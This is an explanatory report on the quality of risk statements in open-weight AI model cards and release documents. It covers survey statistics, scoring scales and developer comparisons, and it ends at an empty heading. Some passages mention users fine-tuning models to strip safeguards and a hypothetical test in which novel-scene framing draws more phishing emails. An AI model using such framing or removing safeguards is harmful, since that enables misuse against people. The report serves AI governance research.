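# How specific and checkable are the risk statements in open-weight AI model releases?

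## What is a risk statement, and when is it specific or checkable?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, modify and, with suitable hardware, run. The weights are the numbers set by training. Well-known open-weight language models include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Open-weight does not mean open-source. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that most developers of open models publish the weights but not the training code and data.

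Developers commonly release open-weight models through Hugging Face, a hosting site, along with release documents. The main one is the model card, which describes the model's uses, tests and limits. Larger developers may add a technical report, a system card (a longer account of safety testing), release notes or a blog post. A risk statement is any sentence in these documents about a hazard, a limitation, a safety test or a safeguard. Examples are "Not suitable for medical advice", "the model refused 95% of harmful requests" and "We removed pages about nerve agents from the training data". The last describes a mitigation, a measure the developer took to reduce a risk. Some developers also publish an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses that may or may not be part of the licence. This shows what the developer disapproves of but gives little information about how the model behaves.

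### From the first proposal to the Hugging Face template

Nine researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018; usually cited as 2019 because it was presented at a conference that January). They objected that people who wanted to use a trained model had no way to find out where it failed. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had discovered that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face, and she went on to document much higher error rates for darker-skinned women. Faults like these came to light only after the products were in use. Makers of electronic components supply datasheets that state how a part performs under given test conditions, and the researchers proposed a similar document for models, one or two pages long.

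"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a card with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The card emphasizes quantitative results, reported for each relevant group of people and with confidence intervals where possible. Under ethical considerations, developers describe who might be harmed, how likely and how severe the harm would be, and what mitigations they used. Developers who cannot answer one of these questions should write that they considered it and do not know.

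The paper's examples are much more specific than the warnings now common. One reads "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). In a sample card for a smile detector, Mitchell and colleagues showed that the detector's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other people, and they noted that they had not tested for skin type. They also acknowledged that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they recommended outside audits as a complement.

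Language models soon had cards too. *Model Card Guidebook* (Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell, 2022) lists cards for GPT-2, GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM, and the same three people wrote the guidance that Hugging Face still offers. On that site, a model's card is its repository's README.md file, which the site displays as the model's front page. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the card "should describe" intended uses and potential limitations, including biases and ethical considerations.

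In Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template*, the section "Bias, Risks, and Limitations" is not labeled optional. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), a survey of 500 cards, follows the template and counts the section as mandatory, though Chae and colleagues call it optional. The template does label "Societal Impact Assessment" optional. In that section, developers report whether they tested the model for dangers to children, non-consensual intimate imagery and violence, and what the results were. Developers who follow the template are therefore expected to warn about risks, but they can leave out the tests behind the warning. In practice, they often publish cards without the warning too.

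The template's definitions are also loose. It defines a limitation as "a likely failure mode", which at least points to something observable, but it defines a risk as "a socially-relevant issue that the model might cause", which almost any sentence would satisfy. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* puts limitations and biases last of six things to cover in a card, after the code samples and benchmark scores, and describes a button that fills the file with placeholder headings. In Hugging Face's user studies, the risk section ranked second among the sections readers look at first, and people also named it as the longest or most challenging to write.

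### Why the documents matter more when the weights are open

A company that runs a closed model, which customers reach only through a website, an app or a programming interface, can still filter what goes in and out after release. Anthropic, for example, screens queries to its models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. A downloaded model comes with no such filter, and nobody can revoke access to it.

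*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the differences in more detail. Users can easily switch off a safety filter shipped with the weights. They can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples, and they have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Copies spread, and the developer cannot recall them. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update had made OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. The developer also cannot monitor how an open-weight model is used, because it runs on other people's machines.

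People make derivative models by altering, merging or distilling existing ones. Distilling means training a new model on the outputs of an old one. Several people often modify an open-weight model in turn, but the original model card describes only the original model.

Whoever downloads an open-weight model has to add filters, pick safe uses and watch for trouble, which the company's staff could do later for a closed model. That person may have little besides the release documents to go on. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, calls good reporting especially critical for open-weight releases because the decision to release is often irreversible. One advantage of open weights is that anyone with the hardware can rerun a developer's test on the same weights, provided the developer has described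 the test.

### Present, specific, checkable, true, adequate

People who say a developer "disclosed the risks" may mean that a risk statement exists, or that it is specific, checkable, true, or adequate to the risk. People easily confuse these meanings, but a statement can have each property without having the next.

A statement is present if it appears in the release documents. It is specific if it names a particular hazard, test, result, limitation or safeguard, so that nobody could paste it unchanged into any other model card. The statement "This model may produce harmful or biased output" is present but generic, because it would fit the card of nearly any language model on Hugging Face.

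A risk statement is checkable if the developer has given enough detail for an outsider to find out whether it is true. Many specific statements don't meet this standard. Suppose a developer writes, "We filtered biological weapons material out of the training data." This is specific, because it names a hazard and a mitigation, and many developers could not honestly write it in their own model cards. But the developer hasn't said how much material it removed or how it found that material. Casper and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they reviewed research on data filtering. Several teams had found that filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, while another had found one version of it ineffective when applied to gpt-oss. Precise comparison was hard because model cards often omit how much data the developer filtered or how much computing power the filtering took.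 Test results can be hard to check too. McCaslin and colleagues mention that OpenAI changed a published biology benchmark from multiple choice to open questions for its o3 model. They grant that the change can make for a better test, but an outsider who runs the published version is not running the test that OpenAI used.

A checkable statement can of course be false. Volkswagen's emissions figures were precise, and outsiders could measure the same cars; the company had manipulated the testing. McCaslin and colleagues cite the case, with others from tobacco and pharmaceuticals, as a warning to AI developers. The fault need not be fraud. A developer may test one version and release another, or mark its own answers too kindly. (When a rerun gives a slightly different score, deciding whether that refutes the claim takes some statistics.)

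Some risk statements are true but inadequate because they do not address the risk that matters. Suppose a developer correctly reports that its model refuses 98% of requests for help with malware, and describes the test fully. An attacker with the weights can fine-tune the model to stop refusing, so the figure does not describe the model the attacker will use. The relevant test for that attacker is a modified-copy test, which measures how the model behaves after someone has retrained or altered it. Sometimes people learn that a statement missed the important risk only through an incident, meaning a recorded event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm.

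A risk statement can hardly be checkable unless it is specific, but it can be true without being either. "May generate harmful content" is true of practically every language model, so it doesn't help a reader choose between two of them. A developer may also have tested a model thoroughly and summarized the work in one vague line, and an outsider cannot tell that developer from one who did no testing.

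### Scales for measuring how much a developer reports

For present purposes, the most careful rule for scoring release documents comes from *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). It covers 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release. Most of the later sources were third-party evaluations, meaning tests by anyone other than the developer, whose own tests are called first-party evaluations. Annotators scored each report from 0 to 3 on each of seven topics, including bias, sensitive content and privacy. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used a simpler scale on 100 Hugging Face cards, marking each topic as absent, mentioned only, or detailed. The two scales line up roughly as follows.

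| Score (Reuel and colleagues) | What the report contains | Typical wording | Nearest label (Mamirov and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No mention of the topic, or only generic references without details of any evaluation | | Absent |
| 1 | A vague mention | "We check for X" or "Our model can exhibit X" | Mentioned only |
| 2 | Concrete information about methods or results, but too little about how the developer obtained them | "Our model scores X% on the Y benchmark" | Detailed |
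| 3 | Enough method to understand or reproduce the evaluation: where applicable, the dataset, metric, design and annotators, with the result set against its assumptions, limits and practical meaning | | Detailed |

Reuel and colleagues adjusted the criteria for environmental and financial costs. A developer who lists the chip type and running time scores 1, because a reader could estimate the costs from them. A score of 2 requires an actual figure for energy, emissions or money, and a 3 also requires the figure's derivation.

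A score of 2 is close to "specific", and a 3 is close to "checkable". The three-step scale merges them. Mamirov and colleagues call a topic detailed when the card contains "specific details, metrics, or actionable content", and a bare percentage can pass that test. However, the same team later had three language models apply this simpler scale to 50 models by majority vote, for less than three dollars in total. The scale works well enough for finding topics that a card leaves out, but much less well for determining whether anyone could repeat a test.

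The line between 0 and 1 on the 0 to 3 scale is a little blurry. "Our model can exhibit bias" scores 1 and a generic reference scores 0, but "may generate harmful content" could be scored either way. This matters because the developers' own reports average 0.77. Annotators still agreed fairly well. Of the 390 items that two people scored separately, they gave the same score to 333 and differed by more than one point on 15.

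A developer who openly writes "we did not test for privacy leaks" gets a 0, the same as one who never raises the subject. This rule fits poorly with the original proposal, in which Mitchell and colleagues asked for such admissions, and an admission is much more useful to a reader than silence. The rule made no practical difference, because Reuel and colleagues found no such admissions while building their dataset.

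More detailed tools exist for narrower subjects. STREAM is a template for what a developer must or should disclose about chemical and biological benchmarks. It has more than two dozen questions about each benchmark, including whether the report states the number of test items, whether anyone compared an automatic grader with human graders, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues stress that they assess the quality of the reporting, not of the tests, and Reuel and colleagues make the same reservation about their scores. A full 3 is therefore possible even if the test is badly designed, the result is false, or nobody thought to look for a particular hazard.

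### One warning, rewritten

Chae and colleagues give "may generate harmful content" as their example of a claim that readers can neither reproduce nor act on. The claim can be fixed in eight steps, shown below for an imaginary model, Heron-8B, with invented figures.

A specific risk statement first names the hazard, as in "Heron-8B may write phishing emails" (messages that trick people into handing over passwords). This lets readers decide whether the warning concerns them. It should concern a company that plans to let strangers send mail through the model, but probably not one that summarises its own weather data. The statement then names the version, such as "Heron-8B-Chat, version 1.2", because developers often release a base model, a chat model and several compressed copies under one name. With the version, readers can check that they have the model the developer tested.

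If the developer names the test set, as in "the phishing requests in public test set T", the reader can check whether the requests are too crude for a real criminal to send, or all in English. The sample size, 400 requests, shows how much the result could be due to luck. A failure rate of 5% means 20 bad answers out of 400, but only one out of 20. The developer also has to name the person or model that judged which answers were harmful. If judge model J marked an answer as a failure only when it contained a usable email, the reader knows what was counted and can have a different judge mark the same answers.

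The test conditions take the most words to describe and are probably what developers leave out most readily. They include whether each request was one message or a long conversation, and whether there was a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text) or an outside filter. With these details, a reader can repeat the test and compare its setting with their own. The reader can also see whether the developer tested the model only with its safeguards on, which would make it look safer than the bare weights that people download.

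Only now does the result mean much: a usable email in 20 of 400 answers. The reader can set it beside another model's figure, and the developer can turn out to be wrong. Last comes the known failure, which tells a user where to put extra protection. The finished statement reads:

> Heron-8B-Chat, version 1.2, can write phishing emails. In March 2026 we gave it the 400 phishing requests in public test set T, one message each, in English, at default settings, with no system prompt and no outside filter. Judge model J, using the marking guide in our repository, found a usable email in 20 answers (5%). A person re-marked 100 of the answers and agreed with J on 93. When we presented the same 400 requests as scenes for a novel, the count rose to 124 (31%). We did not test fine-tuned copies.

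The statement is still under a hundred words, and nearly every item in it has a place in the safety card template that Chae and colleagues drew up for open-weight models. They ask for the size of the test set, the evaluator, the judge model and the date, and have separate lines for direct requests, role-play and gradual escalation. They also ask how much effort it took to remove the safeguards, which Heron's developer has not determined. McCaslin and colleagues would also want to know whether the same person could have written an equally good phishing email without the model. So the statement is specific and checkable, but it does not yet adequately cover attackers who are willing to fine-tune the model.

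### When leaving details out is the responsible choice

Phishing is a mild hazard, but if a developer found a way of questioning a model that drew out correct laboratory advice on a pathogen, a full account of the test would also serve as instructions for misuse. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their standard asks for an example question and answer and a description of elicitation (the techniques a tester uses to bring out the most a model can do), both of which could help an attacker. They advise the developer to leave such details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that party in the report.

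Computer security has long worked in a similar way. Firms hire specialists to break into their systems and describe the vulnerabilities, but they rarely publish the specialists' reports. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes this practice in proposing that regulators receive full methods, including prompts. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) grades the information a company might share with evaluators as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. More detail lets evaluators verify more of the company's claims, but it also increases the amount of information that could leak.

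However, a developer can have other reasons for silence. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that a company might withhold elicitation details because they are commercially valuable or could help attackers. Outsiders can't tell which reason applies. This is a good argument for involving an independent third party, who can, and for limiting what the company may redact. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends narrow redaction rights, with evaluators keeping control of the text and explaining whether any deletion affects their conclusions. This can work in practice, as when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluator METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without their approval.

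*Publish Your Threat Models!* (2025), a software security paper, also argues against secrecy. It urges companies to publish their analyses of how someone might attack their products, after removing details such as staff names and internal links. It warns that omitting a real threat the company has not dealt with is itself a hint to attackers. Open weights strengthen this argument in one way and weaken it in another. An attacker can download the model and probe it in private for as long as they like, so silence hides less than it would for a closed system. But secrecy normally gives a developer time to fix a problem, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot fix the copies already in circulation, so anything it discloses stays useful to an attacker.

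The exception for dangerous details is small. Of the eight details in the Heron statement, an attacker could use only the known failure and perhaps, if the subject were pathogens, the test questions. The version number, sample size, judge and date would not help anyone planning harm. A developer with a dangerous finding has good reason to withhold the prompts that worked, but it can still report that it ran the test, which version it tested, how many times it ran the test, and who outside the company has seen what it withheld.

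## What do ordinary model cards on Hugging Face say about risk?

Most model cards on Hugging Face contain nothing about risk that a developer wrote for that specific model. The exact share that do is less certain, because published estimates of how many cards address risk or safety range from 2% to 75%. The researchers sampled different models and used very different criteria for what to count.

### Cards in 2022

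Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined all 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face as of 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 (43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers sorted each card's sections by topic, using keywords in the headings and text.

Developers had filled in a training section in 74.3% of the model cards and a limitations section in 17.4%. They filled in the limitations section more often for popular models, in 22.1% of cards for the 1,000 most downloaded models and 39.0% for the top 100.

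The team used a program to cluster the sentences in these sections by subject, then named the clusters by hand. Limits of the training data came up in 30.1% of the limitations sections, limits of the model itself in 27.2%, and disclaimers in 11.6%, so at least 31% of the sections had none of the three. In the top 100, only 39 cards had a limitations section, and 89.2% of those sections, or about 35, included a disclaimer. Across all 32,111 cards, about 2% had a limitations section with a disclaimer.

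The popular cards had more of everything, though. Over half of their limitations sections also discussed the training data, and over half discussed the model. The disclaimers vary in quality. "This model is intended for demonstration purposes only" would fit any card. A warning that a medical model is not "a clinical diagnostic tool" at least identifies a use to avoid. Another disclaimer makes companies that deploy the model responsible for mitigating the risks but doesn't describe how the model behaves. The most useful sentence that Liang and colleagues quote is a warning that a summarization model may ignore any text after the first 1,024 tokens, which anyone can check in a few minutes.

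Liang and colleagues also found that the share of cards with a limitations section was falling by almost 0.3 percentage points a week, after allowing for the type of model. But *Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub* (Schölzel, 2024), which looked only at repositories with at least three likes, found that the share of cards with a heading about risk, bias, limitations, safety or ethics rose from 10% to between 15% and 20% over about three years, ending in September 2023. The two trends could both be real if people who published models for others to use were writing more, while more and more casual uploaders wrote nothing. Schölzel also found that developers rarely update a finished card, so faults discovered later may never be added.

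Writing a decent card does not take long. A Hugging Face employee on Liang's team wrote new cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card ran to about 600 words and took 40 minutes on average, which is enough time to write up what people already know about a model but not to run a safety test. Weekly downloads then rose by 29% for one batch of 16 models. The other 26, whose test period included Thanksgiving, did no better than a comparison group.

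### Risk sections with nothing in them

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger count from July 2024. Of 765,973 repositories, 461,181 had a card. A text search for risks, limitations, bias, ethical considerations, misuse and similar terms found 64,116 cards with a risk section.

In 52,983 of those sections, the developer had left Hugging Face's placeholder request for details about risks unchanged. About 1,500 more had no risk content of their own, often because they referred readers to a different card. That left 9,668 cards. Many of these repeated the same text word for word, and removing the duplicates left 2,672.

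Rao and colleagues also applied their method to the 2022 collection that Liang's team had used. The percentages below are shares of all cards.

| | October 2022 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 74,970 | 765,973 |
| Model cards | 32,111 | 461,181 |
| Cards with a risk section | 5,546 (17.3%) or 4,546 (14.2%) | 64,116 (13.9%) |
| Cards with actual risk content | 4,179 (13.0%) | 9,668 (2.1%) |
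| Cards with unique risk content | 322 (1.0%) | 2,672 (0.6%) |

One cell has two numbers because Rao and colleagues give 5,546 in their table and 4,546 in their discussion. They conclude from the larger number that the share of cards with a risk section fell from 17% to 14%. If the smaller number is right, the share would have hardly changed. The smaller number fits their next calculation, which subtracts the 367 sections without content and gets 4,179.

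The drop in the next row is much bigger, and it holds either way. Between the two snapshots, the number of cards grew fourteenfold, while the number with risk content little more than doubled. Sections without content rose from 367 to 54,448. Hugging Face released new card templates and a card-writing tool in December 2022, as Schölzel mentions, only weeks after the first snapshot. The template probably added a risk heading to tens of thousands of cards whose authors never filled it in, so the drop does not necessarily mean that conscientious developers became less careful.

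The blank template also inflates another of the paper's figures. Rao and colleagues report that 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates, but most of those are copies of the unfilled form. Among the 9,668 cards with something written in the section, about 72% still repeated a text that the researchers had already kept from another card.

Surveys that count headings or data fields may have the same problem. The newest large one, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), covers the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, out of 2.9 million on the site. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman ran a tool that converts each repository into a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what went into a model and what its developer has documented. They describe the fields for limitations and responsible use as "weakly represented or missing", though the tool may well have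 missed limitations that a developer mentioned in passing. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an older survey by Pepe and others, in which 18% of 159,000 models came with information about bias.

That is close to Liang's 17.4%, or about one card in six, but a card can have a risk section with no real content. Rao's team is the only one of these to report how many of the sections it found were blank, and for 2024 it found that 85% had no real content. The best available estimate is therefore that about one ordinary card in fifty had real content on risk as of mid-2024. Nobody seems to have repeated that count since.

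### What developers write when they do write something

Rao and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to extract 37,401 individual risks from the cards, almost four per card with content. People checked a sample of 50 cards and agreed with the extraction in 90% of them. After merging repeats and near-repeats, the team had a catalogue of 2,863 distinct risks.

Many of these risk statements are very vague. One is that the model "is not immune from issues that plague modern large language models". Others are that a model "generates confusion", "makes mistakes" or "increases risk to users if used irresponsibly", the last of which is true of almost any tool. The risk listed for one text-to-video model is that it "outputs realistic faces". Rao and colleagues object that this could lead to a dozen different harms and doesn't help anyone prevent them.

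Other entries are quite precise. Some developers name the dialect a model handles badly or mention "jpeg artifacts" (the blocky smudges in heavily compressed images), rather than writing only that it does badly on data unlike its training data. One developer says an emotion classifier is weak on the label "fear". Developers also warn about "texts longer than 128 tokens" and, in one case, "biases toward anime female characters". Users can partly check these claims, for example by giving the model a longer text or a compressed image. But none comes with a measurement, so a user can't tell whether the emotion classifier misses one frightened sentence in ten or nine in ten.

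The catalogue may make developers look vaguer than they are, because the researchers told GPT-4o to rewrite each risk as a verb and an object in at most twenty words. A paragraph with a test result in it could easily have been reduced to "makes mistakes". The researchers read the entries for themes but did not count how many were specific, so the study does not show what percentage were.

It did sort the 37,401 mentions by subject. Discrimination and toxic content made up 44.5%, technical failure 37.3%, and misinformation 10.2%. Misuse by malicious people made up 4.0%, a far smaller share than it has among recorded incidents, and only 116 mentions (0.3%) concerned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. The low number is reasonable for many of these models, because a tool for labelling emotions, for example, will not help anyone build a bomb. But 62% of the models are language models, which people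 can retrain for purposes their developers never intended.

Between 2022 and 2024, the share of misuse risks in the catalogue rose fourfold and the share of privacy and security risks rose sixfold, both from a very low level. Rao and colleagues link these increases to the growing number of models that handle images and sound as well as text.

### The most downloaded models

Even if ordinary cards are mostly empty, the ones people read may be better. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. All but two (99.6%) had a card, and 425 had an explicit licence. They report "safety-specific fields" in 376 (75.2%) and a reference to an acceptable use policy in 106 (21.2%).

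The last figure excludes Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the sample. Including the policy would have raised the share to about 40%. Leaving it out was sensible because neither the cards nor the licences mention it, so someone who downloads a Qwen model and reads everything that comes with it will not find out that the policy exists.

The 75.2% figure is much less reliable. Chae and colleagues searched the cards for words associated with the twelve risk categories in a framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and published the full list. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the list includes "weapon" and "nuclear", but also "capabilit*", where the asterisk stands for any ending. "Capabilities" and "availability" count towards information security. "Synthetic" counts towards obscene and abusive content, presumably because of synthetic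 child abuse imagery, and "environment*" counts towards environmental damage.

Language model developers use these words constantly for other things. Consider this invented sentence:

> The model has strong coding capabilities, learned partly from synthetic data, and can interact with a Python environment.

It contains no risk statement whatever, yet it scores in five of the twelve categories: weapons of mass destruction, information security, abusive content, environmental impact and, thanks to "interact*", the relationship between people and AI. Now take "May produce biased or harmful output". The list has "bias" and "harm" without asterisks, so if the search followed the list literally, a card with this warning and nothing else would score zero. (A looser search would catch it, and would catch even more innocent sentences too.)

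The results suggest that this happened on a large scale. The two most common categories were the two that include "capabilities": information security, with 288 models, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, with 256. Harmful bias came third, with 183. Developers are very unlikely to write about nerve agents and radiation more often than about bias, especially as Rao's team had found that bias was one of the subjects they discussed most and that they almost never mentioned weapons. Even the count for bias may be too high, since "bias" is also the name of a type of parameter in a neural network.

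About three quarters (75.2%) of the most popular models have a card with at least one word from the list. Some of those cards contain careful safety reports and others advertise coding capabilities, and the count does not distinguish between them. The other quarter is more informative, because a card with none of these very common words is unlikely to contain much about risk, unless it is one of the "biased or harmful" kind.

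Chae and colleagues also tested whether more popular models have more thorough cards, and found no relationship between downloads and the number of keywords. R-squared, the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, was below 0.01. This result is weaker than it looks, because a measure this noisy tends to hide real relationships. It also applies only within the top 500 models, all of which are popular. The developer mattered much more than downloads, with many keywords in the cards from Meta and Google and few in Qwen's.

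Across a wider range of models, the more popular ones do tend to have fuller cards. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 66,909 models with at least two likes. The median card was 451 words long in the most downloaded tenth and 234 words in the bottom 80%. The paper also cites an earlier study that graded documentation from 0 to 5, in which the 1,000 most downloaded models scored higher than the 1,000 least downloaded. Together with Liang's figures for the top 100, this suggests that well-known models have better cards than obscure ones, but that downloads aren't a useful guide to card quality among the well-known ones.

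Wu and colleagues also checked the cards of ten popular models by downloads and ten by likes, or 18 in total because two models were in both groups. A keyword check found a section on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. Their example, the card for the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-4, has separate passages on misuse, out-of-scope use, limitations and bias. With only 18 cards, the true share among popular models could be anywhere from about 41% to 87%, and the check would have counted a card that had only a section on intended use. The sampled cards were unusually long, with a median of over 1,000 words.

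Only one of these surveys, by Mamirov and colleagues, graded how much detail the cards gave. It rated 100 cards on eleven topics, marking each topic as absent, mentioned only or detailed. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and performance scores. About 65% included something on safety evaluation and about 60% something on bias and fairness, but developers "rarely described in depth" what they had done on either.

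This pattern is consistent with the other surveys, but the numbers should be treated cautiously. Mamirov and colleagues don't report any human check of the grades or how often two graders agreed. Their later majority vote among three language models shows at best that the language models agreed with one another. They also don't explain how they picked the 100 cards. The 65% figure is almost four times the share of cards in which Liang's team found a limitations section, so they probably picked models that were better documented than average.

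The 100 cards had 947 different section names, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 different headings. A keyword survey that searches for a handful of likely headings will miss some sections, and one that searches the full text will pick up irrelevant sentences, such as those about Python environments. Avoiding these errors requires reading the cards, and so far people have read only small samples.

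### What derivative models inherit

Many of the models on Hugging Face are altered versions of other models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced these family relationships among 1.86 million models. In one typical family, IBM's Granite 3.1 has 146 descendants over five generations. Some are fine-tuned and others are quantized, meaning that their weights are stored less precisely so that they run on smaller machines. IBM wrote the card for Granite 3.1, but the cards for its descendants were left to the people who uploaded them.

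Laufer and colleagues found that the model cards of derived models tend to be shorter than those of their parent models, and rely more often on templates and automatically generated text. Fine-tuning software can fill in the training settings automatically, but it has no information about how the new model will respond to dangerous requests.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) surveyed 6,173 fine-tuned versions and adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify a model) of six open-weight models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-27B. A keyword filter kept 3,734 of their cards, and a language model then answered four yes-or-no questions about each. It judged that 87% of these cards documented the fine-tuning method and 13% documented any safety-related intent or measures. Both figures are rough because the judge was a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The 13% may also include cards that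 advertise the removal of a model's refusals, since that could count as safety-related intent.

The detail that model cards do include is mostly about training. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) includes a survey of 300 cards for fine-tuned language models, which found that developers often give the training setup, including the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. Yet only three of the 300 cards included results from more than one run, and none gave the probability that a run would fall short of a required standard. This matters because companies and users often retrain with the same setup, so the model they deploy is not the one the developer tested.

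Some people copy the parent model's risk section instead. Rao and colleagues suspect this explains why the share of cards with a completed risk section fell. Copying explains the duplicates well, but it alone would not have lowered the share, because a card with a copied section still has a risk section. Blank templates and missing sections explain the fall better.

The more specific a risk statement is, the more likely it is to become false when a developer copies it from a parent model's card to a fine-tuned model's card. "May reflect biases in its training data" is as true of the fine-tuned model as of the parent. But if the parent's developer reported that the model refuses 95% of harmful requests, fine-tuning may have changed that figure completely, and the copied sentence describes a test that nobody has run on the new model. The safety card that Chae and colleagues propose would therefore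 let developers refer to the parent's card but not repeat it word for word.

A few developers do better and explain what carries over from the original model. In an example from Liang and colleagues, someone who had trained Google's language model BERT further warns that the new model "may have the same biases embedded" in it as the original. The warning is limited, but readers can see from it which other card to look at. A link alone can do the same. Rao's team counted cards that only referred to another card as having no risk content. That is reasonable for their purposes but a little unfair to someone who has uploaded a quantized copy. Unless that person has tested the copy, the original developer's tests are the best information available, and a link makes it clear which model they were for.

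Rules about use can disappear along with the warnings. Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to become more permissive from a parent model to the models derived from it, sometimes in violation of the parent's licence. They also found that models under Meta's Llama 3 licence, which includes an acceptable use policy, typically come earlier in a family than models under Apache 2.0, which has no such policy. Someone who downloads a third- or fourth-generation model may therefore get neither the original warnings nor the original developer's list of forbidden uses.

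## How specific are the major developers' release documents?

The major developers write much more about risk than the average uploader on Hugging Face, but they skip most topics and rarely describe a test fully enough for anyone to repeat it. Their ranking depends heavily on what the researchers asked. For example, Meta has the second-highest score of 54 developers in one survey but earns only one point out of ten in another for its reporting on risks and mitigations.

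### Detail on social impacts

Reuel and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using the 0 to 3 scale described earlier. They collected 186 release reports between July and October 2025. Four of the seven topics they scored concern the model's behavior: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, performance disparity (whether the model works worse for some groups, such as speakers of certain languages) and privacy. The other three are environmental costs, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They counted everything a developer published at a model's launch as one report, so developers didn't lose points for putting details in a technical report instead of the model card.

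Third-party reports averaged 2.64, compared with 0.77 for developers' own reports. The 0.77 seems to include results that developers published some time after release, which tend to be more detailed. The paper's quarterly averages give a score of about 0.56 for release documents alone, roughly halfway between no mention and a vague one.

The comparison with outsiders is a little unfair to developers. A developer who never mentions privacy gets a 0 for it, but researchers who publish a paper on bias are scored only on bias, not on the other six topics. About two thirds of the scores for release documents (873 of 1,302) are zeros. The other scores average about 1.7, close to the score for a concrete result with little explanation of the method. So developers lose far more points on topics where they offer nothing of substance than on tests they only partly explain.

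Half the reports scored 0 even on sensitive content, the topic developers covered best. The share scoring 0 was 67% for bias, 83% for privacy and 92% for working conditions.

Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored the reports. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.75 on a sample of 20 models' release reports and 0.83 on later reports (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Reuel and colleagues found that differences in how strictly annotators scored could not explain the gap between developers and outsiders. On sensitive content, annotators disagreed mostly because particular reports were hard to score. Given this level of disagreement, differences of a few hundredths between two developers' scores are not meaningful.

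The seven topics do not include dangerous capabilities, such as giving useful help with biological weapons, so a developer gets no credit here for reporting on biological risk, however long or careful the report. For the same reason, Reuel and colleagues left out joint evaluations with METR, the UK AI Security Institute and similar bodies.

### Scores by developer

The table gives average scores for release documents from nine developers that have published open-weight models. The fourth column averages only the four topics that concern the model's behavior. It excludes environmental and financial costs because they are not risks that a user takes on by downloading a model.

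| Developer | Open / closed releases | All seven topics | Four topics on behavior | Highest-scoring topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 6 / 9 | 1.30 | 1.65 | Bias and sensitive content (2.00 each) |
| Meta | 7 / 1 | 1.18 | 1.13 | Environmental costs (2.75) |
| DeepSeek | 5 / 0 | 0.77 | 0.90 | Financial costs (1.40) |
| OpenAI | 3 / 14 | 0.74 | 1.10 | Bias (1.47) |
| IBM | 2 / 0 | 0.71 | 0.75 | Environmental costs (1.50) |
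| Ai2 | 6 / 0 | 0.60 | 0.38 | Environmental costs (1.50) |
| Alibaba | 10 / 0 | 0.33 | 0.48 | Performance disparity (1.40) |
| Mistral | 8 / 3 | 0.32 | 0.52 | Performance disparity (1.36) |
| Z.ai | 6 / 1 | 0.29 | 0.43 | Sensitive content (1.43) |

Google has the highest average score, but that average combines six open-weight releases with nine closed ones, so it isn't a reliable guide to Gemma. OpenAI's average is an even less reliable guide to gpt-oss. Much of Meta's overall score comes from its carbon emissions figures, and DeepSeek did best on training costs.

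Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, falls from sixth place to last when the cost topics and working conditions are left out. This is a little surprising, because Ai2 publishes its training data and code as well as its weights. Outsiders can at least use these to investigate bias or privacy much better than they can with the other developers' models.

Alibaba and Mistral both did best on performance disparity, probably because it includes test results in several languages, which developers have a commercial reason to publish anyway.

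### Changes over time

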